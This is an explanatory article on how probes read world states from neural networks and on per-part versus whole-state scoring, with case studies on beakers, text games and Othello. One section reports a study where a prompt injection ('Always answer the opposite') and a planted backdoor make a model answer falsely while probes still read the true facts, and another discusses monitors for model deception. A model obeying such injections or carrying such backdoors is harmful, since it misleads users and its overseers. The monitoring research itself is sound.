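# Graded and pass-fail scoring of the world models that neural networks learn

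## Probes, world states and the two kinds of score

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts numbers in this arithmetic, called parameters, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Many networks train only on sequences, such as the moves of recorded games, the turns of taxi rides or the words of ordinary text. Each sequence reflects a situation that it doesn't describe directly. For example, a list of moves determines what is on every square of a board, even though the list contains no picture of the board. Researchers therefore ask whether a network trained only on the lists also represents the boards, and how accurately.

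The world state of such an environment is the set of facts that hold at one moment, such as the contents of every square. A world model is a network's internal or implied representation of those states and, in stronger senses of the term, of the rules by which they change. The stronger senses are common. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a model of hidden states, the observations they produce and the effects of actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) puts the step from a state and an action to the next state at the core. It also notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its generated frames look, while a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by reward) judges it by task performance, which makes their reports of progress impossible to compare. A similar problem arises even when everyone agrees on the true state, because there are several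 ways to score a partly correct reading of it.

### How a probe works

While a neural network processes an input, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, the list has 4,096 entries for each word or word fragment. Individual entries may not mean anything to a human reader, so researchers train a separate, much smaller program, called a probe, to extract facts from the list.

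*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general procedure. To apply it to a board game, a researcher first freezes a fully trained network so that its parameters no longer change. She runs it on games whose boards she knows from an ordinary game program, records the activations at one layer, and pairs each record with a fact such as "square C is empty". She fits the probe to some of the pairs and scores it on the rest, because a probe with enough parameters can match any list of answers it was fitted to.

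A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, once for each possible answer. The probe picks the answer with the largest total, and a formula called softmax turns the totals into probabilities. A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds one or two layers of intermediate units between the activations and the totals, and can pick up combinations that a weighted sum misses. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is absent, since the activations may hold it in a form that no weighted sum recovers. But a high-capacity probe, according to the same survey, may learn the task itself instead of revealing structure that was already there.

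### Inside the network and at its outputs

A tester can also study the network's outputs instead of its activations. They compare the network's moves with the legal ones, or its suggested turns with the streets that exist, and infer from the matches and mismatches which states the network distinguishes.

Kenneth Li's 2023 article in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, illustrates the difference between output tests and probes with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their moves in the board game Othello, and after many games it starts calling legal moves of its own. Counting its legal calls is an output test, which doesn't show how the crow produces them. One of the players then finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current board. This discovery corresponds to a successful probe.

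A system can produce good outputs without containing a world model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. Under their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function maps its internal state to a simplified image of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner whose network takes input from a camera, the world is a real living room and the simplified image is the robot's position on a floor plan.

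Much depends on the word "simple" here. It often means linear, and without some such limit almost any network would qualify. Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model learned only if no comparably simple function computes the same image directly from the input data, and emergent only if none computes it from the output. They call it causal if it also determines some aspect of what the network does. The definition covers states and leaves the effects of actions to later work. It is written as an equality, but Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, where what counts as good depends on the context.

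### One board, several scores

Suppose a board has four squares, each of them empty, black or white, and a researcher has trained one probe per square. On one position the probes give these answers:

| Square | True content | Probe's top answer | Probability given to the true content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | black | black | 0.9 |
| B | white | white | 0.6 |
| C | empty | empty | 0.9 |
| D | black | empty | 0.4 |

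The prediction gets 3 of the 4 squares right, so its score by square is 0.75. Its score by whole board is 0, because one square is wrong. The probability it gives to the truth averages 0.70 per square, and multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.19 for the true board as a whole.

If the probe for square D is instead confidently wrong and gives black a probability of only 0.05, the score by square is still 0.75 and the score by board is still 0, but the probability of the true board falls from 0.19 to 0.02. Researchers usually take the negative logarithm of this probability, which gives a penalty in bits. The penalty rises from 2.4 to 5.4 bits, close to the 6.3 bits of a probe that assigns equal probability to every possible board. Unlike the scores by square and by board, the probability of the true board distinguishes a near miss from a confident error.

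The same choice has a long history in multi-label classification, the task of attaching a set of labels to an item. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) gives the usual names for the two scores. The Hamming score is the share of labels that are right, and exact match, or subset accuracy, is the share of items with every label right. Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues (2020), in *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions*, criticise both as extreme. Where most labels do not apply to most items, a program that rejects every label does well on the Hamming score. Exact match gives an item no credit whether one label is wrong or many are. Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues construct a family of scores in between, which attach weights to groups of labels, so that getting two labels right together can earn more than the total for getting each right alone.

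Wu and Zhu (2020) state in *Multi-label classification* that the share of items with any error is at least the share of wrong labels, and at most that share times the number of labels. If 10% of squares are wrong on the four-square board, between 10% and 40% of boards are wrong. The low figure holds when every square on a wrong board is wrong, and the high one when each wrong board has a single wrong square. With 64 squares and 1% of them wrong, the range runs from 1% to 64% of boards, so on a large board the score by square barely limits what the score by board can be.

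The best answer can depend on the score, as Hüllermeier and colleagues show with three labels. The same can happen on the small board if each square is simply empty or occupied. Suppose the evidence leaves a 28% chance that all four squares are empty, and an 18% chance for each of the four boards with exactly one empty square. Each square is then occupied with probability 54%, so the best guess for each square is "occupied", even though a fully occupied board is impossible. Guessing "all empty" gets fewer squares right on average (46%) but gets the whole board right 28% of the time. Training a separate probe for each square targets the per-square score, so a poor exact-match result may partly reflect that choice of probe and not the network.

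### Three choices in every score

Reporting a score involves three decisions that discussions often conflate. The researcher chooses a unit to score, such as a square, a board, a game or a whole network. She also decides whether a unit can earn partial credit, and whether to publish an average over units or a verdict such as "this network tracks the board".

A phrase like "graded score" can mislead, because a graded score may be an average of pass-fail tests. If a probe gets every square right on 620 of 1,000 boards, it scores 62%, but each board is marked only pass or fail. Ordinary probe accuracy is calculated the same way, with squares in place of boards. A pass-fail verdict can also rest on graded measurements, as when somebody declares a map good enough because its average error in distance is under a kilometre.

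Readers also can't always tell from a score which scoring decisions produced it. A scorer can count the squares of the example board as four pass-fail units, or treat the board as one unit with partial credit for each correct square. Both methods give 75%, and their averages agree over any collection of boards of the same size. The averages can differ when sizes vary, because a described scene with ten objects counts as much as a scene with two if the scene is the unit, but five times as much if the object is the unit.

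### Baselines and control tasks

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. To judge, we need a baseline, which is the score we could reach without using what the trained network has learned. The simplest baseline is the score from always guessing the most common label. A more demanding one is the score of the same probe when it is trained on an untrained network with random parameters. Some studies also estimate a ceiling, for instance from human performance or from a model trained directly on the probing task.

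A probe can score almost as well on an untrained layer as on a trained one. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used linear probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. Accuracy was 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained layer that processed the same basic word vectors. The untrained layer's random weights do not erase a word's identity, which largely determines whether it is a noun or a verb.

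Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how well a probe can do by memorising. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the MLP's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity was also higher for the second layer (31.4) than for its untrained counterpart (20.6), although their accuracies differed by only 0.3 points.

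Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents them as a check on the probe's own capacity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them for probes that predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will work when transplanted. States from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. To test for this, one control gives all states at a position the same random label. Probes of a game board might need a similar control for the number of moves played, which alone predicts a good deal about which squares are full.

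A finer score can also distinguish real labels from random ones when accuracy is misleading. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how many bits it takes to transmit the true labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. On ELMo's bottom layer, an MLP probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the code for the random tags was much longer, at 267 kilobits compared with 163 for the real ones.

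To put scores with different baselines on one scale, one can compute

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

which is 0 at the baseline, 1 for a perfect result and negative for anything worse than the baseline. ELMo's second layer, measured against the untrained one, gets (0.966 − 0.963)/(1 − 0.963), or about 0.08. The correction matters most when scores by part and by whole stand side by side. Suppose that a probe gets 75% of squares and 30% of boards right, that two thirds of all squares are empty, and that the commonest board turns up 10% of the time. The corrected scores are 0.25 and 0.22. Most of the apparent gap came from the baselines. The result does depend on which baseline one picks, so a corrected score means little unless its author names it.

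### Readable and used

High probe accuracy shows that information can be read from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov attributes this gap to the probing procedure, because the probe and the network are trained separately and the probe's score doesn't depend on the network's own task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) compared networks whose training task required a property, such as verb tense, with networks whose task did not. The probes performed about equally well on both.

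To test whether a network uses the state its activations represent, a researcher alters them to represent a different state and checks whether the output changes to match. In The Gradient's parable, a player secretly rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only on the rearranged board.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found probes that pass the reading test but fail this one. They trained linear probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B. They then replaced the value along the probe's direction in one person's activations with another person's value, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. Intervening with the ordinary least squares probe, which fitted the data best, gave a squared error of 13.7, the same as no intervention. A ridge probe, which is trained with a penalty on large weights, fitted the birth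 years less closely but reduced the error to 7.1.

The reason lies in how the fit sets its weights. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations, the weight is

$$w = \frac{c}{v + \lambda/n}$$

where c is the direction's covariance with the birth year, v its variance, n the number of examples and λ the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, a tiny accidental covariance divided by an even tinier variance yields a huge weight on a direction that has no effect on the output. Held-out data exposed the fault in Llama. They did not expose it in a small network trained on an artificial random process, where the least-squares probe read unseen states about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe and still could not steer the output. Emneby and colleagues studied probes for continuous quantities in two networks, and they leave a matching analysis of classifiers, the kind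 of probe that reads board squares, to future work.

A network can also contain the right information and still give a wrong answer. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts containing a list of words assigned to named keys, a few hundred tokens of filler, and then a request for the word under one key. They collected the trials on which Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, answered with the wrong word from the list. All of these trials count as failures when the model is scored by its outputs, but a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right word in 74% of them, against about 2% by chance.

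## Situations described in text, scored by object and by whole state

If a text opens with "the first beaker has 2 green" and continues with "drain 1 from the first beaker", one unit of green liquid remains, though the text never states this. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether language models represent such unstated results. They reported two scores, one that counts objects and one that counts whole situations. On the beaker texts, their best model scored 75.5% by object and 14.3% by situation.

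### Beakers and rooms

The two models were BART and T5. Each has an encoder, which turns a text into activations, and a decoder, which generates a continuation from them. Both had learned from large collections of ordinary text (pretraining), and Li, Nye and Andreas trained them further (fine-tuning) on one of two special kinds of text.

Each Alchemy text begins with the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The model learns to predict the next instruction. The text never states the contents again, but a reader can work them out with certainty from the instructions. TextWorld texts are transcripts of computer-generated adventure games, with room descriptions, a player's commands and the game's replies. The player may not have opened every chest or entered every room, so the transcript can leave some facts unknown.

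The facts are propositions, such as "the second beaker has 3 red" or "the key is in the chest". Following a branch of linguistics called dynamic semantics, Li, Nye and Andreas treat a text as narrowing down a set of possible situations. A proposition is true if it holds in all the situations that remain, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. In Alchemy only one situation remains, so nothing is unknown. For TextWorld they needed a rule for what a player could know, so they trained a second BART model to predict the facts from the transcript. They labelled a proposition unknown when this model was unsure, which means that part of the answer key comes from a neural network.

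The probe has three parts. A proposition embedder writes the proposition out as a sentence and averages the encoder's activations over it. A localizer selects which activations of the text to inspect. In Alchemy, it selects those for the words that give the beaker's initial contents, and in TextWorld, it selects those for every mention of the objects concerned. A linear classifier then compares the proposition's averaged activations with the selected ones and returns a truth value. In Alchemy, it picks the best-matching contents for each beaker. If a beaker's contents have changed, the probe has to recover the new contents from the activations for the words that state the old ones.

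### Entity EM and State EM

Entity exact match (EM) is the percentage of objects, or pairs of objects, for which the probe labels every proposition correctly. State EM is the percentage of situations for which it labels every proposition correctly. Both are pass-fail scores, but Entity EM serves as the graded score for a situation because it gives partial credit when the probe is fully correct on only some of the objects or pairs.

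| What the probe reads | Alchemy, Entity EM | Alchemy, State EM | TextWorld, Entity EM | TextWorld, State EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5, pretraining only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| BART, pretraining only | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
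| No network: "no change" | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| No network: commonest final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The last two rows are baselines that use no neural network. One predicts that every object stays in its initial state, and the other predicts each object's most frequent final state.

The choice of score changes several comparisons. In Alchemy, T5 and BART are half a point apart when scored by beaker, but T5 gets almost twice as many whole states right. Fine-tuning T5 adds 1.4 points to its score by beaker and more than triples its score by whole state. In TextWorld, the baseline that guesses the most common state scores higher than the "no change" baseline by object but lower by whole state.

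### How errors on parts add up

If the probe's errors on the seven beakers were independent and equally likely, the share of fully correct states would be the share of correct beakers raised to the seventh power. For T5 this is

$$0.755^7 \approx 0.140$$

and the measured figure is 14.3%. A single error rate of about one beaker in four is enough to produce both of T5's scores.

The same calculation for BART gives 0.750⁷, or about 13%, but the probe got only 7.6% of states right. Error rates reported in an appendix explain much of the gap. The probe was wrong on 13.3% of unchanged beakers and 44.6% of changed ones, and unequal accuracies give a smaller product than equal ones with the same average. Since 62.7% of beakers were unchanged, about 2.6 of the seven had changed in an average state, and the estimate falls to 0.554^2.6 × 0.867^4.4, or about 11%. (The appendix also gives the average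 number of wrong beakers as 2.7 out of seven, which must be a slip, since its error rate of 25.0% amounts to 1.75.)

The rest of the gap comes from how the errors are spread over the states, since the same number of errors makes more states wrong when fewer fall in each state. After one instruction, the probe got 11.3% of beakers wrong, or 0.8 of a beaker per state. Independent errors at that rate would leave 43% of states fully right, but if every wrong state had one wrong beaker, only 21% would be fully right. After two, three and four instructions, the error rates were 24.7%, 30.4% and 33.4%. If the four lengths are equally common, as the overall rate of 25.0% suggests, independent errors would leave 18% of all states fully right, and the lowest possible share at these error rates is about 5%. BART's 7.6% is close to that minimum, probably because nearly every state contains at least one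 changed beaker and the probe tends to get changed beakers wrong.

### A high floor and a low one

The "no change" baseline gets 62.7% of beakers right by copying the opening description, but it gets no whole state right because the instructions change something in each. T5's beaker score of 75.5% is only 12.8 points better than ignoring every instruction, so on its own it would greatly overstate how much tracking the probe found. The whole-state score of 14.3% could understate it, since the untrained network and both baselines score below 1%. After the previous section's correction for the untrained network, T5 scores 0.30 by beaker and 0.14 by state.

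Neither average separates the probe's accuracy on beakers that changed from its accuracy on those that didn't. BART's error rates do, and they work out to 86.7% accuracy on unchanged beakers and 55.4% on changed ones. Copying the initial contents would score 100% and 0%. On the beakers it got wrong, the probe answered "empty" in 63.2% of cases and gave the initial contents in the other 36.8%.

The same split matters when the model writes out the next state itself, rather than a probe reading it from the model. *RLVR-World* (2025) used a pass-fail reward to train a language model to predict the next state of text games. The model was right in 73.57% of cases where the player's action changed nothing, 33.14% of cases where it changed something, and 57.01% overall. About 59% of the test cases must therefore have been unchanged, so always predicting "no change" would have scored slightly higher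 overall than the trained model. The model's gain over ordinary fine-tuning was 34.7 points on unchanged cases and 8.9 on changed ones.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts that describe seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with a phrase like "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes uses the activations at the last word to predict where each of 100 possible objects is. Most of these objects do not appear in a given text, so a probe can score well by always answering "not present". The paper therefore also reports accuracy on only the objects that the text mentions. In CodeLlama-13B, a language model trained on program code, this accuracy stayed below 0.3, with chance at about 0.12. A second set of probes, which predicted only whether an object is in the box asked about, reached almost 0.9,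 with chance at about 0.5.

They conclude that the model collects the relevant facts once the question is clear, rather than keeping a running record of all seven boxes. A poor whole-state score may therefore also mean that the network represents one part of the state well and the rest hardly at all, because its task needs only that part.

Tang and colleagues also found an error that even a perfect exact-match score on the usual box texts would not rule out. When an instruction removes an object from one box, the models tend to suppress that object in every box. This causes no mistakes as long as each object exists only once and the instruction names the right box. But when a hat was put in Box 3 and the next instruction was to remove the hat from Box 0, CodeLlama-13B wrongly removed the hat from Box 3 in 84% of trials, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%.

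### Which facts sink a state

TextWorld's failures have a different source from Alchemy's. With BART, the probe got all the properties (such as whether a door is open) right in 94.5% of situations, but all the relations between objects right in only 49.6%. The error rate was highest for compass directions between rooms, at 11.8%, compared with 0.04% for whether something is open. The layout of the rooms is the same in every game. State EM therefore marks many situations wrong because of errors about a map that never changes, so it is little help in judging whether the model has kept track of the key.

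High Entity EM in TextWorld is also weaker evidence than it looks. When Li, Nye and Andreas tried to read each object's state from the words for a different, randomly chosen object, Entity EM fell only from 94.6% to 93.2% for T5 and from 91.3% to 88.9% for BART. By contrast, reading a beaker's state in Alchemy from the words for another beaker was barely more accurate than guessing the most common state. So the Alchemy models attach facts to particular objects much more clearly, although their scores are lower.

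A strict score also depends heavily on the model used to read the activations. Li, Nye and Andreas trained a BART decoder to write out the final Alchemy state from the same activations, and it got 53.5% of states right, compared with 7.55% for the linear probe. It got none right when the encoder was untrained. The activations evidently support much better reconstructions than the linear probe produces, but a decoder this powerful may do some of the state updating itself.

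To test whether the models use the information the probe decodes, the researchers took two texts with the same opening, one of which then empties beaker 1 and the other beaker 2. They copied the activations for beaker 2 from the second text into the first, so that the result should represent both beakers as empty. T5 then generated an instruction compatible with both being empty 75.4% of the time, up from 37.9% without the copied activations. For BART, the rate rose from 20.4% to 57.7%. However, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), a doctoral thesis, evaluated such models by their predictions instead of with a probe, and its results suggested that they either do not capture the world state or do not use it.

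### Reading a set of propositions

Li, Nye and Andreas give their probe a proposition and get back a truth value. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built probes that assemble the propositions themselves. They wanted to detect when a model's answers depart from the text it has processed. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food, which makes six propositions, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy). They used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. They fitted the probes on texts with fixed wording, and also tested them on the same kind of facts rewritten as stories and on Spanish translations of the stories.

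Feng and colleagues first find a direction for each country, name, food and occupation by taking the average activation for that concept and subtracting the average over its category. A word counts as "Italy" if its activation lines up with the Italy direction better than with any other country's, and the match passes a threshold. If no country's match passes the threshold, the probe assigns no country to the word.

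The second step, called binding, determines who lives in Italy. Earlier work had found that the activations for "Carol" and "Italy" each contain a component that marks them as belonging together. To find the directions that carry these marks, Feng and colleagues take a text about two people and shift the activations to the midpoint between the two marks. The model can no longer tell who lives where, and its probability of a correct answer drops to 0.5. They then push a name's activation in some direction x and a country's in some direction y, with the opposite pushes for the other person. The average probability of a correct answer, F(x, y), rises above 0.5 only if x and y fit together. The matrix of second derivatives

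$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y)$$

records which pairs of directions fit, and its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, form the binding subspace. The finished probe attaches each country, food or occupation to the name whose activation is most similar to it within this subspace.

To compare the probe's set of propositions A with the true set B, Feng and colleagues use exact match and the Jaccard index, which is the size of the overlap divided by the size of the combined set:

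$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the probe misses one of six propositions and adds nothing, the index is 5/6, or 0.83. If it assigns Carol's country to Samuel, it gets five propositions right, misses one and invents one, so the index is 5/7, or 0.71. The exact-match score is 0 in both cases.

The Jaccard index has a high floor here as well. A probe that recognises every word but attaches everything to the same person gets three of its six propositions right. The predicted and true propositions together make a set of nine, so the index is 0.33. When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the score on the fixed-wording texts was also 0.33 by Jaccard index, and 0.00 by exact match. They point out that random guessing scores near zero on both measures, because there are so many countries and foods to guess from, but the sensible zero point for the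 Jaccard index in a test of who does what is about a third.

Both measures also require deciding whether two propositions are the same, which is harder when a model writes its state as free text. *MemWM* (2026) objects to exact match on such text because it marks harmless paraphrases as wrong, and to word overlap because a prediction can share most words with the truth and still name the wrong object. The paper converts the prediction and the truth to structured facts and scores each kind of fact separately, for instance by exact match for categories and by relative error for prices.

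### Faithful inside, unfaithful outside

Feng and colleagues compared the probes with prompting, which means asking the model about each fact directly. They then interfered with the model's answers, either by placing a prompt injection, "Always answer the opposite", before the text or by adding a backdoor, which they did by fine-tuning the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts.

| Text | Prompting, exact match | Prompting, Jaccard | Probes, exact match | Probes, Jaccard |
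|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Story | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Fixed wording, injection | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Story, injection | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, injection | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Spanish, backdoor | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

By either score, the injection ruined the model's answers but barely changed the probes' readings. Feng and colleagues infer that language models often form a faithful model of their input but report it unfaithfully. For the backdoor, the strength of the evidence depends on the score. The Jaccard index of 0.68 is well above the floor, but the probes recovered the full set of facts for only one text in eleven.

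A single weak part lowers exact match, as it did with the beakers. On the Spanish texts, the probes found the right set of names in 92% of cases, countries in 88%, occupations in 74% and foods in 58%. Even with perfect binding, exact match could not exceed 58%, and it would be about 35% if the four kinds of error were independent.

This matters for a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the probes' set of propositions differs from the model's answers. On ordinary English stories, the model answers everything correctly 93% of the time and the probes read everything correctly 55% of the time, so at least 38% of stories would set off a false alarm. Comparing the sets one proposition at a time would at least confine each false alarm to the proposition that the probes misread.

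The probes are also less accurate when the word order is unusual. Feng and colleagues tested texts that introduce Alice and Bob and then give the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". Exact match fell to 44%. Random binding would give 25%, and binding by order of mention would give 0%. In 78% of the failures, the probe assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring a different person for each country raised exact match to 76%. With three people, the similarity measure no longer clearly separated the second from the third.

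A third test, of gender bias, used texts that specified the genders of two people in stereotypically male or female occupations. The model's answers and the probes were both less accurate when the text went against the stereotype, but the probes' accuracy fell less. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, repeated this test on the same model with a new probe. This probe uses the activation for a word like "female" to predict where the person and the relation each come in the order of introduction. Dai and colleagues estimated the earlier results from published bar charts. The model's prompted answers were right in 100% of stereotypical cases and 56% of the others, the probes of Feng and colleagues in 93% and 83%, and the new probe in 95% and 94%. Some of the apparent bias inside the model therefore came from the earlier probe.

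*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), another follow-up, also found that probes can sometimes read the correct binding from a model's hidden state when the model answers wrongly. But a fair comparison should include decoders trained on the scores the model gives to the candidate answers, since these scores may favour the wrong answer and still contain traces of the right one. On a sample of errors from late in training, this comparison did not support the idea that the hidden state held more information than the scores. This weakens the case that the model's internal state is more accurate than its output, at least for these errors.

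All of these studies treat the proposition as the smallest unit worth scoring. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a reason for this in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested a monitoring method with this weakness, which examines only a slice of a network's activations containing concepts that the network can put into words. Probes could identify who fills which role almost perfectly from the full activations, but from this slice they did no better than from a random slice of the same size. A monitor that relied on this slice would respond similarly to "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model", and it would get full marks on both if it were scored by counting correct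 concepts.

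## Othello boards read from a network's activations

The parable of the crow retells a real experiment. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then tried to read the board from its activations. A short program can work out the true board from any list of moves, so the correct answers involve no guesses, unlike those for TextWorld. Linear probes failed on this network in 2022 but succeeded in 2023, after a second group of researchers changed the labels on the squares.

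### The game and the network

In Othello, two players place discs, black for one and white for the other, on a board of 8 by 8 squares. Four discs occupy the central squares at the start. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who cannot do this misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. Discs never leave the board, so the list of moves directly shows which squares are full. The discs' colours are harder to work out because a disc may change colour many times.

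Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has eight layers, with 512 activations for each move in the list, and it outputs a probability for each of the 60 squares outside the centre. The input identifies each square only by an arbitrary number, which doesn't show which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

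Li and colleagues first checked how often the network's most probable next move was illegal. The rate was 0.01% for the copy trained on random games, 5.17% for the copy trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games do not explain the low rates, because when they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the rate was still 0.02% on games the network could not have seen.

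Checking only the most probable move is lenient. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, had a version of the network generate 1,000 whole games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. Every move was legal in 885 of the games, which works out to about one illegal move in 475.

### Errors per square

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. On the copy trained on random games, linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, while the error rate of nonlinear probes with one hidden layer fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer. On the copy trained on championship games, the lowest nonlinear error rate was 9.4%.

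On an untrained network, the error rates were 27% to 29% for linear probes and 25% to 26% for nonlinear ones. Always answering "empty" is wrong on 53% of squares. (A footnote in the paper gives this error rate as 47%, but that must be the accuracy, since on average about 30 of the 64 squares are empty.)

The untrained network's activations probably preserve which moves have occurred but very little about colours, which would explain why it seems to do surprisingly well. A probe that could tell which squares were full, but guessed their colours at random, would be wrong on half of the full squares, or about 26% of all squares. The nonlinear probe's 1.7% error rate also understates its error rate on discs, because it includes the easier empty squares. If the probe makes all its errors on full squares, it gets about 3.2% of the discs wrong.

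Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, set a more demanding baseline with a classifier that receives, for each square, which player placed a disc there and how long ago, but nothing about captures. It gets about 80% of squares right. Any accuracy above that has to come from information about which discs changed colour.

Expressed in error rates, the corrected score from the first section is 1 minus the probe's error rate divided by the baseline's. Applied to the best probes of Li and colleagues, it gives:

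| Baseline | Baseline's error | Linear probe (20.4% error) | Nonlinear probe (1.7% error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "empty" | 53% | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Same kind of probe, untrained network | 27.6% (linear), 26.2% (nonlinear) | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Who placed each disc, without captures | 20% | −0.02 | 0.92 |

The last row borrows Garg's baseline, which comes from a different sample of random games. Across the baselines, the linear probe's score drops from respectable to zero, while the nonlinear probe's score barely changes. Garg's own nonlinear probe was less accurate, at 89%, and closed only 45% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Garg treats the figure as a lower bound because that probe was trained on only about 4,700 positions per square.

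Leaving easy squares out can change a score as much as changing the baseline does. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) tried to reconstruct chess boards from features found in the first layer of a chess-playing network. Excluding pieces still on their starting squares lowered the reconstruction's score from 0.52 out of 1 to 0.01.

### Black and white, mine and yours

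Li and colleagues concluded from the poor results of the linear probes that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained probes on the same network to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly higher than the 98.7% they obtained with nonlinear probes for black and white.

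A little algebra shows how a change of labels can do this. Suppose that the activations contain a number *m*, which is +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose they also contain a number *p*, which is +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when *m* and *p* are equal, that is, when their product is +1. A linear probe can only compute a total of the form

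$$am + bp + c$$

and has to give black discs a higher total than white ones. There are two ways for the disc to be black (*m* = *p* = 1 and *m* = *p* = −1), and the totals for these add up to 2*c*. The totals for the two ways of being white also add up to 2*c*. So both black totals cannot lie above a threshold while both white totals lie below it. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, and a linear probe for "mine" just needs to read *m*.

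*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the nonlinear probe in the original result computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. The relabelling also answers this worry, since a linear probe now suffices. In Garg's tests on the same network and positions, the linear probe for black and white scored −0.30 after correction for the baseline without captures, and the one for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.92.

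Nanda and colleagues' own baselines are harder to use. One is a linear probe on an untrained network, which they report as 34% to 37% accurate. Always answering "empty" would be more accurate, so this probe cannot be a fair comparison. The other baseline picks the most common content for each square at each point in the game and is right 61.8% of the time. Relative to this second baseline, the corrected score is 0.99.

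*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* notes that linear probes had also worked in chess-playing networks for "mine" and "yours" but not for white and black. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on games with altered Othello rules, including one in which trapped discs disappear. Linear probes again read "mine", "yours" and "empty" accurately.

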